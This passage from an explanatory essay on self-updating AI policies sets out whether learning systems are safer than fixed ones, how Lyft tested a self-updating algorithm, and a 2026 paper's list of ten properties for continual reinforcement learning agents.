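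Another objection is that a fixed policy is safer because its developers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy becomes less safe as the world changes, and that human intervention has risks too. This is a reason to update systems, but not necessarily to let them update themselves. Even a fixed learning rule can produce very different behaviour after different histories, and developers can test only a few of those histories. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They tested their algorithm by repeatedly switching between the old and new policies in live use.

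Current agents do not yet learn well throughout a long deployment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties for an agent that has one continuous life, limited resources and no outside signal that its task has changed. These include keeping useful skills while remaining able to learn new ones, and connecting rewards with actions taken long before. An agent can avoid forgetting by storing all its experience or by using a separate model for each task, but its memory then has to keep growing. Existing methods may achieve some of these properties separately, but as of October 2026 Meinert and colleagues knew of no published evaluation in which a single agent had all ten.
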